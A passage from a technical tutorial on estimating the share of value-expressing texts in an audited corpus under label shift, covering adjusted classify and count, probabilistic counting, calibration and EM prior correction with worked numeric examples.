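Label shift makes a prediction that an auditor can test without new labels. As *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) sets out, both corpora must be mixtures of the same class distributions, in different proportions. Suppose that the annotated texts have these scores (the numbers are invented):

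| Score | Texts with the value | Texts without the value |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 10% | 80% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 20% | 15% |
| Above 0.7 | 70% | 5% |

If label shift holds, between 15% and 20% of the audited texts should score in the middle band, whatever the true share is. If 35% do, no share fits and label shift is false. With finer bands, the auditor finds the share whose mixture comes closest to the observed scores and checks the remaining gap. *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift* (Vaz, Izbicki and Stern, 2018) develops a formal test of this kind. The test needs scores because yes/no flags are too easy to fit. In the running example, any flagged share from 5% to 80% matches some true share exactly. Even with scores, a good fit doesn't prove label shift, since other changes can produce the same scores.

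When each text has one of several values, *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) also requires the class distributions to be linearly independent, which rules out a class whose distribution is a mix of the others. If the scores for fairness texts had exactly the same distribution as the scores for an equal mix of honesty and tolerance texts, an auditor could swap fairness texts for that mix in the estimate without changing the fit.

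Lipton and colleagues propose a simpler test, which checks whether the classifier's outputs have the same distribution in both corpora. It can detect a change, but covariate shift and concept shift sometimes trigger it too, so the auditor can't tell from a positive result which correction to use.

A corrected share below 0% or above 100% is another warning that the classifier's error rates may differ between the annotated sample and the audited data. ACC subtracts the false-positive rate from the flagged share and divides by Youden's J. If the classifier in the running example flags only 3% of the audited texts, the corrected share is (0.03 − 0.05)/0.75, or −2.7%. Chance can produce a slightly negative result. With 900 annotated texts that lack the value, the false-positive rate of 5% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so chance could easily explain a flagged share of 4.5%,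 but 3% suggests that the error rates have changed. Many implementations replace negative results with zero, which hides the problem, so auditors should check the corrected share before it is replaced.

An auditor can also compare error rates within the annotated sample by topic, length and source. Suppose that specificity is 0.98 on chat and 0.90 on long factual answers, and that 62.5% of the annotated texts without the value are chat. The overall specificity is 0.95. If only 20% of the texts without the value in the audited corpus are chat, specificity falls to 0.916. With a true share of 1% and an unchanged sensitivity of 0.80, the classifier flags 9.1% of the texts, and ACC with the annotated sample's error rates gives an estimate of 5.5%.

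The remedy is to correct each group separately with its own error rates. This assumes that the share may change within each group but the texts with a given label in that group stay the same, an assumption that *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) formalises. It also requires enough annotated texts in every group, which is difficult for rare values. Comparing groups is also useful for PCC. In Wu and Resnick's data, a YouTube comment with a score of 0.5 was more likely to be toxic than a comment with the same score on the other two platforms, so one calibration for all three would have been wrong.

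### What unlabelled texts cannot show

None of these checks can establish which kind of shift has occurred. Suppose that there are only two distinct texts, one that the classifier flags and one that it doesn't, so that the flag contains all the information in a text. The annotated corpus has the usual figures, and the classifier flags 5.75% of the audited corpus. Two calculations are possible:

- If p(x|y) is unchanged, the share is (0.0575 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 1%.
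- If p(y|x) is unchanged, the share is 0.0575 × 0.64 + 0.9425 × 0.023 = 5.8%.

In the annotated corpus, 0.64 is the precision and 0.023 is the fraction of unflagged texts that have the value. Both results fit all the labelled and unlabelled data perfectly, and a larger audited corpus would not help choose between them. Concept shift is even harder to detect, because a new codebook can change the share without any change in the texts.

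Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general version of this result. Working out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data requires assumptions that determine p(y|x) for that data, even when the labelled distribution and the new mix of texts are known exactly. In their example, the texts follow two overlapping bell curves whose proportions change. Label shift and covariate shift both fit the data, but they imply different error rates for any classifier.

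Annotators can distinguish between the two explanations by labeling a few texts from the audited corpus. Of 50 texts the classifier flagged there, about 7 should contain the value if the share is 1%, and about 32 if it is 5.8%.

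## Correcting the count with the classifier's error rates

An auditor who knows a classifier's sensitivity and specificity can undo the bias in its count. Solving the formula for the flagged share gives the true share:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the running example, the classifier flags 5.75% of the audited corpus. The corrected share is (0.0575 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0075/0.75 = 1%, which matches the true share.

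Suppose the classifier flags 5,750 of the 100,000 texts in the audited corpus. If no text had the value, the classifier would flag about 5,000 by mistake. Each text with the value adds 0.75 to the expected number of flags, because its chance of being flagged is 0.80 instead of 0.05. Dividing the 750 extra flags by 0.75 gives an estimate of 1,000 texts with the value.

The denominator is Youden's J. It is zero only when the classifier flags texts with and without the value at the same rate, in which case its flags contain no information about the share. The formula still works when J is negative, since, as Forman points out, reversing the classifier's outputs leads to the same equation. For example, a classifier that gets every label wrong has a J of −1, and the formula recovers the true share exactly.

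### One formula, several names

Tasche traces the formula to Gart and Buck, who compared a screening test with a reference test in 1966. In *Semi-Automated Estimation of Weighted Rates* (2022), Sadinle, Bouyarmane and colleagues cite two more early derivations, one from 1970 for bacterial screening and one from 1982 for sorting machines. The best-known version is by Rogan and Gladen, who showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence. Medical statisticians call the corrected figure the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

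The formula was also familiar in machine learning by 2002. As Tasche notes, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker considered it the standard approach when they proposed an alternative that year. They called it the confusion matrix method. Forman derived it again in 2005 as the "adjusted count", and in 2008 gave several ways to make it more stable. Quantification researchers now usually call it adjusted classify and count, or ACC. Lipton, Wang and Smola derived the general form for any number of classes in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. They called it black-box shift estimation because it needs only a classifier's outputs and works even if the classifier is inaccurate or badly calibrated. They learned of the earlier work in epidemiology only after submitting their paper.

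Their version first estimates a weight for each class, equal to its share in the new corpus divided by its share in the old one. In the running example, the weight is 0.01/0.10 = 0.1 for texts with the value and 0.99/0.90 = 1.1 for texts without it. Multiplying the weights by the old shares gives the same answer as ACC. A developer can also use the weights in retraining, to make the annotated sample count as if it had the new corpus's shares.

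Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimates converge on the true shares as both datasets grow, under three conditions. Label shift must hold, every class in the new corpus must also occur in the annotated sample, and the confusion matrix must be invertible, which is the multi-class equivalent of a non-zero J. An audit fails the second condition if the corpus contains a value that the annotators never saw.

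### Several values

When each text has exactly one of several values, the auditor corrects all the shares together:

1. Run the classifier on annotated texts that it was not trained on, and calculate the confusion matrix.
2. Run the classifier on the audited corpus and record the share of texts given each label.
3. Write one equation per label, setting its reported share equal to the sum of the unknown true shares, each multiplied by the probability that the classifier gives such texts that label.
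4. Solve the equations, allowing only shares that are at least zero and sum to one.

The earlier example with three values had reported shares of 84.2% for usefulness, 11.1% for empathy and 4.7% for justice. With U, E and J* for the true shares, the equations are:

- 0.842 = 0.92 U + 0.15 E + 0.10 J*
- 0.111 = 0.05 U + 0.80 E + 0.10 J*
- 0.047 = 0.03 U + 0.05 E + 0.80 J*

Since the shares sum to one, we can replace U with 1 − E − J*. The second equation then becomes 0.75 E + 0.05 J* = 0.061, and the third becomes 0.02 E + 0.77 J* = 0.017. Solving these gives E = 8% and J* = 2%, which leaves 90% for usefulness. All three match the true shares.

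Real data rarely fit the equations this well. Suppose the same classifier labels another corpus as 89% usefulness, 8.5% empathy and 2.5% justice. The equations then give 96.1%, 4.7% and −0.8%, but a share can't be negative. A quick fix is to set justice to zero and rescale the other two, which gives 95.3% and 4.7%. Constrained least squares is better founded. It finds the possible shares whose predicted label shares are closest to the reported ones, which here are 95.7%, 4.3% and 0%.

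Hopkins and King, who worked on classifying political texts, proposed the constrained version independently of Forman. In the *Proceedings of the 2nd International Workshop on Learning to Quantify* (2022), Bunse compares it with the alternatives, including Bunse's own variant, which searches over unrestricted numbers and converts them into positive shares that sum to one. Both the constrained version and Bunse's variant did better than plain matrix inversion in these tests.

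A simpler approach is to correct each value separately, as a yes/no question against all the others. The results need clipping and rescaling, and they can be wrong even under perfect label shift. Suppose the annotated sample has the shares in the first example, where the classifier labels 3.2% of the texts without justice as justice. In a corpus with 50% usefulness, 48% empathy and 2% justice, the classifier reports 5.5% justice. The yes/no correction gives 3.0%, because the classifier mistakes empathy texts for justice more often than it does usefulness texts, and empathy texts make up more of the non-justice texts in this corpus than in the annotated sample. Correcting with the full matrix gives the true 2%.

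### Measuring the error rates on held-out texts

A classifier usually does better on its own training texts than on new ones, so error rates measured on the training texts are usually too low. Suppose the classifier in the running example has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99 on its training texts. Correcting the flagged share of 5.75% with those figures gives (0.0575 − 0.01)/0.94 = 5.1%, which removes little of the bias.

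One solution is to set aside part of the annotated sample for measuring the error rates, but when only a few dozen texts have the value, this leaves few of them for training. Forman therefore uses cross-validation, which divides the annotated sample into parts, often ten, and tests a classifier on each part after training it on the rest. Every text then contributes to the error rates, but no classifier labels a text it was trained on. Forman also spreads the positive examples evenly across the parts, so that every part has at least one if there are enough.

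Cross-validation measures slightly different classifiers from the one that labels the audited corpus, because each is trained on less data. Splitting the data into more parts reduces the difference, and Forman's experiments used 50. A prompted language model may have no training set, but the same problem arises if the auditor rewrites the prompt until it works well on the annotated texts. The final error rates should come from texts the auditor didn't use to choose the prompt.

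### The variance of the corrected share

The correction replaces a bias with extra random error. The flagged share, the sensitivity and the specificity are all estimates, so an error in any of them affects the corrected share. If the three estimates are independent, the delta method approximates the variance of the corrected share. It multiplies each estimate's variance by the square of the rate at which the corrected share changes with that estimate, then adds the three products.

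Let f be the flagged share among n audited texts and p the corrected share. Let Se be the sensitivity, measured on n₁ annotated texts with the value, and Sp the specificity, measured on n₀ texts without it. Differentiating the formula gives these rates of change:

- with the flagged share: 1/J
- with the sensitivity: −p/J
- with the specificity: (1 − p)/J

Each input is a proportion, so its variance is the proportion times one minus the proportion, divided by the number of texts. The result is:

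variance ≈ [f(1 − f)/n + p² Se(1 − Se)/n₁ + (1 − p)² Sp(1 − Sp)/n₀] / J²

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent large-sample formula for language models that grade answers. Kloos and colleagues treat the number of audited texts with the value as fixed, and their first term is slightly smaller. Their version suits an auditor who classifies a whole corpus instead of sampling from it.

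The running example has 100 annotated texts with the value, 900 without it, and 100,000 audited texts. At a true share of 1%, the standard error is 0.97 percentage points, about as large as the share itself, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.9% to 2.9%. Nearly 99% of the variance comes from the specificity term, so classifying more of the corpus would hardly help. Even with unlimited audited texts, the standard error would be 0.96 points. To reduce it to 0.25 points, the auditor would need about 16,500 annotated texts without the value.

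When the true share is 10%, the standard error is about the same, at 1.03 percentage points, but it is small relative to the share. The sensitivity term also matters more, because there are more texts that the classifier could miss.

Dividing by J² makes the estimate much noisier when the classifier is weak. With the same numbers of texts and a true share of 1%, a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.80 has a J of 0.50 and a standard error of 2.7 points. If both rates are 0.55, J is 0.10 and the standard error is 16.5 points. The estimator would still converge on the true share with enough texts, but this much noise makes it useless in practice.

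When few texts are annotated, the uncorrected share can be closer to the truth than the corrected one. Suppose the true share is 10% and the auditor has annotated 10 texts with the value and 90 without it. The corrected share then has a standard error of about 3.2 points, while the uncorrected share is off by 2.5 points. Tasche notes that published results for the correction are mixed, although most experiments were designed to satisfy label shift. One suggested reason is that the error rates were inaccurate.

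With several values, a nearly singular confusion matrix is the equivalent of a small J. This happens when the classifier labels the texts of two values in almost the same proportions. Suppose a corpus contains only honesty and candour, and the classifier labels 52% of honesty texts and 48% of candour texts as honesty. If it labels 50% of the corpus as honesty, the corrected share is 50%, but if it labels 51%, the corrected share is 75%. If the classifier can distinguish two such values from the rest of a larger taxonomy, the auditor can still estimate their combined share, so it may be best to merge them.

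Lipton and colleagues use a matrix of the joint probabilities of true and predicted labels. They prove an upper bound on the squared error that grows with the inverse square of the matrix's smallest eigenvalue. This eigenvalue is zero if the classifier can't distinguish two classes. For a perfect classifier, it equals the rarest class's share of the annotated sample, so the bound is weaker when a value has very few annotated examples, however good the classifier is.

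If the matrix is exactly singular, plain inversion fails. This happened to Bunse at two of the five settings tried for a classifier with 28 classes. At the time, the QuaPy library returned the uncorrected count in such cases, so auditors should check whether their software has applied a correction. A substitute called the pseudo-inverse always gives an answer, but when many sets of shares fit equally well, it returns the one with the smallest sum of squares, and there is no practical reason to prefer that one.

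### Choosing a threshold

Most classifiers give each text a score and flag those above a threshold. Each threshold has its own sensitivity, specificity and flagged share. Kloos and colleagues show that, under label shift and with accurate error rates, the corrected share is right on average at every threshold. An auditor can therefore choose the threshold that makes the estimate most stable, even if that threshold is poor for labelling individual texts.

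Forman proposed several rules for doing this:

- **Max** uses the threshold with the largest J, which keeps the denominator as far from zero as possible.
- **X** uses the threshold where the false-positive rate equals the miss rate, so that sensitivity equals specificity. Tasche shows that a classifier of this kind, if it ranks texts as well as possible, also has the smallest worst-case error for an uncorrected count.
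- **T50** uses the threshold where the sensitivity is 0.50. A classifier trained on few positive examples may flag almost nothing at its usual threshold, and this rule lowers the threshold until it catches half of them.
- **Median Sweep** calculates a corrected share at every threshold, discards those where J is one quarter or less, and takes the median of the rest. No single badly measured threshold can then determine the answer.

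The best threshold depends on the share. The figures below come from the variance formula, with the same numbers of texts as before. The middle row is the running example, and the other two rows show invented thresholds for the same classifier.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Standard error at a 1% share (points) | Standard error at a 40% share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
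| Middle | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| High | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.7 | 4.1 |

Max would give the low threshold, which is the best of the three for a common value and the worst for a rare one. T50 would give the high threshold, which halves the standard error at 1% despite its smaller J. For rare values, a specificity close to one matters more than a large J, because almost all the uncertainty comes from false positives.

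Kloos and colleagues regard Median Sweep's cut-off of one quarter as arbitrary. Their alternative, Continuous Sweep, fits a smooth curve to the scores in each class, because error rates counted from a limited number of texts are jumpy. It then averages the corrected shares over a continuous range of thresholds. Using the smooth curves and the average, the researchers could derive a formula for the variance, which the method uses to choose the cut-off. On a set of product reviews, the chosen cut-off was 0.40. The method depends on the shape of the curves, and it did worse than Median Sweep when the researchers fitted symmetrical curves to heavily skewed scores.

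### When the error rates are wrong

None of these rules helps if the classifier's error rates in the audited corpus differ from those in the annotated sample. Suppose specificity is 0.95 in the annotated sample but 0.97 in the audited corpus. If the true share is 1%, the classifier flags 0.80 × 1% + 0.03 × 99% = 3.77% of the texts. The auditor, still using 0.95, calculates a share of (0.0377 − 0.05)/0.75 = −1.6%, which is impossible, even though the classifier is more accurate than the auditor assumed.

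If specificity is really 0.93, the flagged share is 7.73% and the corrected share is 3.6%. This error is about as large as the other, but the result looks plausible. Errors in sensitivity affect the result much less when the share is low. If sensitivity is really 0.70 instead of 0.80, the corrected share is 0.87%.

Forman limits the corrected count to between 0% and 100%, so −1.6% becomes 0%. A reader may take the 0% as evidence that the value is absent.

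Clipping also biases the estimates upward when the negative ones are due to chance. With the 1,000 annotated texts used above, a value with a true share of 0.1% gets a negative estimate about 46% of the time. Clipping raises these estimates to zero and leaves the positive ones unchanged, so the average estimate becomes about 0.44%, more than four times the true share. In an audit of dozens of rare values, nearly half would appear absent and most of the others much too common. Publishing the unclipped estimates with their intervals avoids this bias.

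### When the classifier flags nothing

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand. A language model judged each conversation, and an automatic gate reported failures. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate reported no failures, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. With a flagged share of zero, the correction gives (specificity − 1)/J, which is zero or negative when J is positive. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, without independent human labels, the lack of reported failures gives no information about the true rate.

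That conclusion depends on not knowing the gate's sensitivity. If human labels had shown that the gate caught 80% of failures and raised no false alarms, zero reports in 100 conversations would put the true rate below about 4%. Here, its sensitivity to the defects was close to zero. The gate reported a failure only if the chatbot crashed, did not reply or broke a fixed rule, and it did not use the judge's scores. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220 conversations, and the gate passed all 220. With a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of one, the formula becomes 0/0.

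The same could happen in an audit of values if a prompt defines a value so narrowly that the language model never assigns it. The measured rate would be 0% for every corpus, and the auditor could discover the problem only by having people label texts the model had not flagged.

The formula can produce an estimate when a gate reports some failures, but if the gate's sensitivity is low, the estimate depends heavily on its specificity. For a gate with a sensitivity of 0.20 that reports failures in 10% of conversations, Zhang and colleagues calculate a true rate of 50% if specificity is 1 and 33% if it is 0.95. They present these figures only as an illustration because they had not measured specificity and had based the sensitivity on recurring problems, not individual conversations.

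## Adding up probabilities instead of labels

A classifier that flags every text scoring above 0.5 treats a score of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99. Probabilistic classify and count (PCC) keeps the scores and averages them:

PCC estimate = sum of the predicted probabilities ÷ number of texts

Adding up probabilities helps when a value is rarely the most likely label. In the earlier example, 1,000 texts each had a 30% chance of expressing justice. Classify and count gives a total of 0 justice texts, while PCC gives 1,000 × 0.3 = 300, the expected number.

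### Why the average is right where the scores are calibrated

Scores are calibrated on a corpus if, for every score s, a fraction s of the texts with that score have the value. Sort such a corpus into groups of texts with equal scores. A group of m texts adds m × s to the sum of the probabilities, and it also contains m × s texts with the value. Adding up the groups therefore gives the number of texts with the value, and dividing by the size of the corpus gives the share. Moreo proves this for a finite corpus and for a whole population. In symbols, with S for the score:

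E[S] = E[P(y = 1|S)] = P(y = 1)

The average over a random sample from that corpus varies by chance, but it is unbiased.

An auditor can turn flags into calibrated scores. In the running example, every flagged text gets a score of 0.64, the precision, and every unflagged text gets 0.023, the fraction of unflagged texts that have the value. The scores add up to 80 for the 125 flagged texts and 20 for the 875 unflagged texts. The total is 100 texts, or 10%, the true share.

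PCC can estimate the frequency correctly even if the classifier isn't fully calibrated, because scores that are too high for some texts and too low for others may average out. Calibrated scores can also be uninformative. A classifier that gives every text a score of 0.10 is perfectly calibrated on the annotated corpus, but it can't tell any two texts apart.

### The pull towards the annotated share

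Under label shift the same two scores give the wrong answer:

| True share | Classify and count | PCC |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 10% |
| 20% | 20% | 14.6% |
| 40% | 35% | 23.9% |

In the 1% corpus, only 14% of flagged texts have the value, but PCC still counts each of them as 0.64 of a text.

The average score within each class shows how large the error will be. Texts with the value have an average score of 0.80 × 0.64 + 0.20 × 0.023 = 0.517. For texts without it, the average is 0.05 × 0.64 + 0.95 × 0.023 = 0.054. Label shift leaves both averages unchanged, so:

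PCC estimate = 0.517 × true share + 0.054 × (1 − true share)

At the annotated share of 10% this gives exactly 10%, and subtracting that case leaves:

PCC estimate − 10% = 0.463 × (true share − 10%)

PCC therefore captures less than half of any change from the annotated share. For calibrated scores, the factor 0.463 equals the variance of the scores in the annotated corpus divided by annotated share × (1 − annotated share). This factor is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that gives every text the same score. With a weak classifier, even a very well-calibrated one, PCC estimates will be close to the annotated share for every corpus, and an auditor could mistake this for evidence that the corpora are alike.

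The PCC estimate also looks more reliable than it is because its standard error is small. With 1,000 annotated texts and a large audited corpus, the standard error is about 0.5 points, roughly half that of ACC, but the estimate is 5.8% and the true share is 1%. Scores of 0.139 and 0.002 would be calibrated on the 1% corpus and average to 1%, but the auditor would need to know the true share to calculate them. EM prior correction, covered in the next section, estimates the share and the scores together.

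### Correcting the average

Probabilistic adjusted classify and count (PACC) solves the formula for the true share, as ACC does for flags:

true share = (average score − average score without the value) / (average score with the value − average score without the value)

The auditor measures the two class averages on annotated texts that the classifier was not trained on. For the 1% corpus, the formula gives (0.0583 − 0.0537)/0.463 = 1%, and for the 40% corpus it gives (0.2389 − 0.0537)/0.463 = 40%.

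Bella, Ferri and colleagues (2010) introduced the method in *Quantification via Probability Estimators*. They argued that probabilities carry more information than flags, though earlier researchers had dismissed probability estimates for this task without much analysis. In *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts*, Biswas and Mukherjee (2020) needed to estimate how the share of people who reoffend changes within groups of defendants. They chose the method over ACC because they found it more robust on small datasets.

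With only two possible scores, PACC and ACC are the same estimator, so any advantage of PACC must come from finer scores. The three thresholds in the previous section's table divide the texts into four bands, with calibrated scores of about 0.85, 0.45, 0.14 and 0.01. In this example, with the same numbers of texts as before, PACC has a lower standard error than ACC at the middle threshold when the true share is 1% (0.8 points compared with 1.0), and a slightly higher one when it is 40% (2.4 points compared with 2.2).

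Like ACC, PACC relies on label shift. Bella, Ferri and colleagues (2014), in *Aggregative quantification for regression*, assume instead that p(y|x) carries over to new data unless the concept has changed. If p(y|x) does carry over, the 5.8% from PCC could be the true share, and PACC would wrongly lower it to 1%.

### Making scores match frequencies

To check calibration, an auditor groups held-out annotated texts into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the fraction of its texts that have the value. If the two differ, the auditor can fit a function that converts raw scores into better probabilities.

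Platt scaling fits a logistic regression to held-out labels, with the classifier's score as the only input. If z is the raw score in log-odds, the new probability is 1/(1 + exp(−(az + b))), where a stretches or compresses the scores and b moves them all up or down. Temperature scaling has one parameter, T, and uses 1/(1 + exp(−z/T)). A temperature above 1 brings probabilities closer to 0.5. With T = 2, for example, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.81.

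Temperature scaling has no b, which matters when counting rare values. The class weights in the earlier example multiplied every text's odds by nine, so a text with a 10% chance of having the value scored 0.5. Temperature scaling can't correct that score, because 0.5 has log-odds of zero, and zero divided by any temperature is still zero. Platt scaling can undo the weighting by setting b to −2.2, the negative natural logarithm of nine.

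Neural classifiers usually need some such correction. Moreo, citing 2017 work by Guo and colleagues, describes them as typically overconfident. The usual training loss helps explain why. For each text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label, which is 0.105 at a probability of 0.90 and 0.010 at 0.99. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss by making scores more extreme, even after the network labels every training text correctly. The network still makes mistakes on new texts, so its scores there are too extreme for its accuracy. If every score reached 0 or 1, PCC would be the same as classify and count, and the estimate in the running example would return to 12.5%.

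Fitting the function on the annotated sample makes the scores right for that sample, but they can be wrong for a collection with a different mix of texts or a different share of texts that express the value. Annotating more texts from the same source reduces the random error in the fitted function but doesn't solve this problem.

### Scores from a prompted language model

If a prompt asks whether a text expresses honesty, the software may be able to read the probabilities that the model's next token is "yes" or "no". Dividing the probability of "yes" by the sum of the two gives a score between 0 and 1. This score is the relative probability of a word after a particular prompt, so rewording the question can change it. If the model reasons before it answers, the reasoning has often already determined the answer, so the score can be close to 0 or 1 even for a borderline text. Running the prompt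 several times and taking the fraction of "yes" answers can recover some of the uncertainty.

An auditor can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. The model generates that figure as text, so it may not match how often the value is actually present. If the model writes "90%" for 200 annotated texts and 126 of them have the value, the calibrated score for "90%" is 0.63. Models may use only a few round figures, and the auditor can then calibrate each one separately, given enough annotated texts.

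When PCC uses uncalibrated scores from a prompted model, the auditor also can't predict whether the average will be too high or too low. A trained classifier's estimates lean towards the share in its training data, which the auditor knows, but nobody knows the corresponding share for a prompted model. Calibrating the scores on the annotated sample removes this uncertainty, although the estimates then lean towards that sample's share.

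PACC can use the model's raw stated confidences because it only requires that each class's average be the same in the annotated texts and the audited corpus, and that the two averages differ. Suppose stated confidence averages 0.85 on annotated texts with the value and 0.30 on those without it. If it averages 0.3055 on the audited corpus, the corrected share is (0.3055 − 0.30)/(0.85 − 0.30) = 1%. A new version of the model or a new prompt requires new averages.

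### When calibrated probabilities were enough

Card and Smith (2018) argued in *The Importance of Calibration for Estimating Proportions from Annotations* that most research on estimating shares had assumed intrinsic labels, which exist before the text is written, although annotators usually supply extrinsic labels. They recommended PCC with calibrated probabilities for extrinsic labels because they expected the probability of a label given the text, p(y|x), to stay the same, especially with trained annotators.

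They also treated annotation as partly random. If 60% of annotators would say that a text expresses empathy, that text adds 0.6 to the total, and nobody has to decide which annotators are wrong. This suits value labels because annotators often disagree on them.

Their classifier was a logistic regression on words and short phrases. Its main setting controls how strongly training penalises large weights, and researchers would normally choose the setting with the best F1. Card and Smith tried 11 settings, splitting the training texts into five parts, and chose the one with the lowest calibration error on held-out texts. They then trained on earlier texts and estimated shares in later ones, using four datasets:

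| Dataset | Label | Kind | Annotated texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | How the article frames an issue, such as in economic or moral terms | Extrinsic | 500 or 2,000 |
| Amazon reviews | Whether readers find the review helpful | Extrinsic | 500 or 4,000 |
| Yelp reviews | Which of two cities the review comes from | Intrinsic | 500 or 4,000 |
| Tweets | Positive or negative sentiment, taken from emoticons that the researchers then removed | Intrinsic | 500 or 4,000 |

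Classify and count had a larger average error in every setting than assuming that the share had not changed. PCC tuned for F1 also did not beat that assumption with 500 annotated texts. Calibrated PCC had the lowest average error on both extrinsic datasets at both sample sizes. On news articles with 500 annotated texts, it was significantly better than every alternative except Platt scaling. ACC did worse on average than uncorrected counts on the extrinsic datasets. No method was clearly best on the intrinsic datasets.

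The shares mostly changed little over time, which favours a method that leans towards the annotated share. To test a larger change, Card and Smith trained on 5,000 tweets, 62.5% of them positive, then deleted positive or negative tweets from one day's data. ACC was far more accurate than PCC when the difference in shares was large, but not when it was small. Deleting tweets by label creates label shift, so this test doesn't show which method would be more accurate if readers' labels changed as much naturally. The news results are the best evidence for calibrated PCC, which was more accurate there than assuming no change. But Card and Smith warned that every method sometimes made large errors, and advised auditors who can access the target corpus to label a random sample of it instead.

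Tasche (2016) explains why results from small changes are a poor guide to large ones. The paper examines a proposal to avoid corrections by training classifiers to give the right total on their training data. Under label shift, the resulting count is still right only at its crossover. In Tasche's example, 25% of the training texts have the label. Scores follow a bell curve centred on 2 for texts with the label and on 0 for the rest, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of about 1.36 makes the training count exact, but it gives an estimate of 12% when the true share is 5%, and 41% when it is 50%.

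The argument extends to PCC, whose estimate also changes linearly with the true share. In the running example, calibration moves the true share at which the estimate is right from 20% to 10%, a share the auditor already knows from the annotated sample. Calibration also increases the worst-case error. Tasche proves that the error of a plain count under label shift never exceeds the larger of the false-positive rate and the miss rate, which is 20 points here. If every text had the value, PCC would report 51.7%, an error of 48 points.

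Moreo shows that calibration and share estimation are equivalent in principle. Averaging a perfect calibrator's scores over the audited corpus gives the exact share. Conversely, a method that always found the right share could be applied to each group of texts with the same raw score, and the share it found would be that group's calibrated score. Either tool would also give the classifier's accuracy. The equivalence assumes a tool that works on the audited corpus without labels, so reducing one task to the other doesn't remove the difficulty.

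Moreo also tested practical methods on film and business reviews, training on one source and testing on samples with a growing share of reviews from another. PCC was the best of the standard methods for estimating shares. With one neural classifier trained on Rotten Tomatoes and tested on mixtures with Yelp, PCC's average error was 6.4 points, compared with 9.4 for classify and count and between 11 and 13 for PACC and two other methods designed for label shift. Averaging probabilities from TransCal, a calibration method that gives more weight to labelled texts resembling the new ones, reduced the error to 3.4.

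But all these review datasets were half positive and half negative, so the true share stayed close to 50%. Always answering 50% would have given an average error of about 2.5 points in samples of 250 reviews, which is lower than any of these results. TransCal may therefore have done well by keeping its estimates close to the training share. In Moreo's label-shift tests on other data, where the true share varied from 0% to 100%, TransCal had the worst average rank of thirteen methods and PACC had the second best.

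## Re-estimating the shares with the EM algorithm

A classifier's probabilities depend on how common the value was in the data the classifier was trained on. To correct them for the audited corpus, the auditor needs to know the value's share of that corpus, but to calculate that share, they need to average the corrected probabilities. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) shows how to estimate both together.

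Saerens and colleagues had medical classifiers in mind. Researchers often recruit equal numbers of people with and without a disease, so a classifier trained on those people gives probabilities that would be right only if half of all patients were ill. Saerens and colleagues wanted better probabilities for individual patients and described the estimated shares as a by-product. Quantification researchers now use the method mainly for the shares. They call it SLD, after the inventors' initials, or EMQ.

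### Rescaling a probability

Let s be a text's calibrated probability of having the value in the annotated corpus, p the share there (the old share) and q the share in the audited corpus (the new share). By Bayes' rule, the probability of drawing this text from the texts with the value is s × p(x)/p. Under label shift, that probability is the same in the audited corpus. Applying Bayes' rule again with the new share gives the new probability:

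new probability = s(q/p) / [s(q/p) + (1 − s)(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

In the running example, where the share falls from 10% to 1%, s(q/p) for a flagged text is 0.64 × 0.1 = 0.064, and the other term is 0.36 × 1.1 = 0.396. The new probability is 0.064/0.46 = 0.139 for a flagged text and 0.002 for an unflagged one. When each text has one of several values, the auditor multiplies each value's probability by its own ratio of new to old share, then divides each product by their total so that the results sum to one.

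### The likelihood of a share

The auditor can estimate q by finding the share that makes the audited texts most probable. Under label shift, the audited corpus is a mixture of texts with the value and texts without it, so the probability of drawing text x is q p(x|y=1) + (1 − q) p(x|y=0). The likelihood of q is the product of these probabilities over all the audited texts.

Modelling the distribution of whole texts would be very hard, but Bayes' rule makes it unnecessary. The mixture equals p(x) × [s(q/p) + (1 − s)(1 − q)/(1 − p)], where p(x) is the text's probability in the annotated corpus. That factor does not depend on q, so the auditor can drop it and maximise:

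L(q) = sum over the audited texts of log[s(q/p) + (1 − s)(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

This requires only the scores and the old share. In the running example, the bracket is 0.4 + 6q for a flagged text and about 1.09 − 0.86q for an unflagged one. Raising q makes flagged texts more probable and unflagged texts less probable. With 5,750 flagged and 94,250 unflagged texts, the two effects balance at q = 1%.

### The algorithm

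Expectation-maximisation, or EM, is a general way to find maximum-likelihood estimates when some of the data are missing. Here the missing data are the labels of the audited texts. The steps are:

1. Calculate a calibrated probability for every audited text, and set the current share to the old share.
2. Rescale each text's original probability, using the current share as q.
3. Average the rescaled probabilities. The average becomes the current share.
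4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the share stops changing.

In the running example, the share falls quickly at first and then slowly:

| Round | Probability, flagged texts | Probability, unflagged texts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.023 | 5.8% |
| 2 | 0.498 | 0.013 | 4.1% |
| 3 | 0.405 | 0.009 | 3.2% |
| 4 | 0.343 | 0.007 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 0.204 | 0.003 | 1.5% |
| 20 | 0.156 | 0.002 | 1.1% |
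| Limit | 0.139 | 0.002 | 1.0% |

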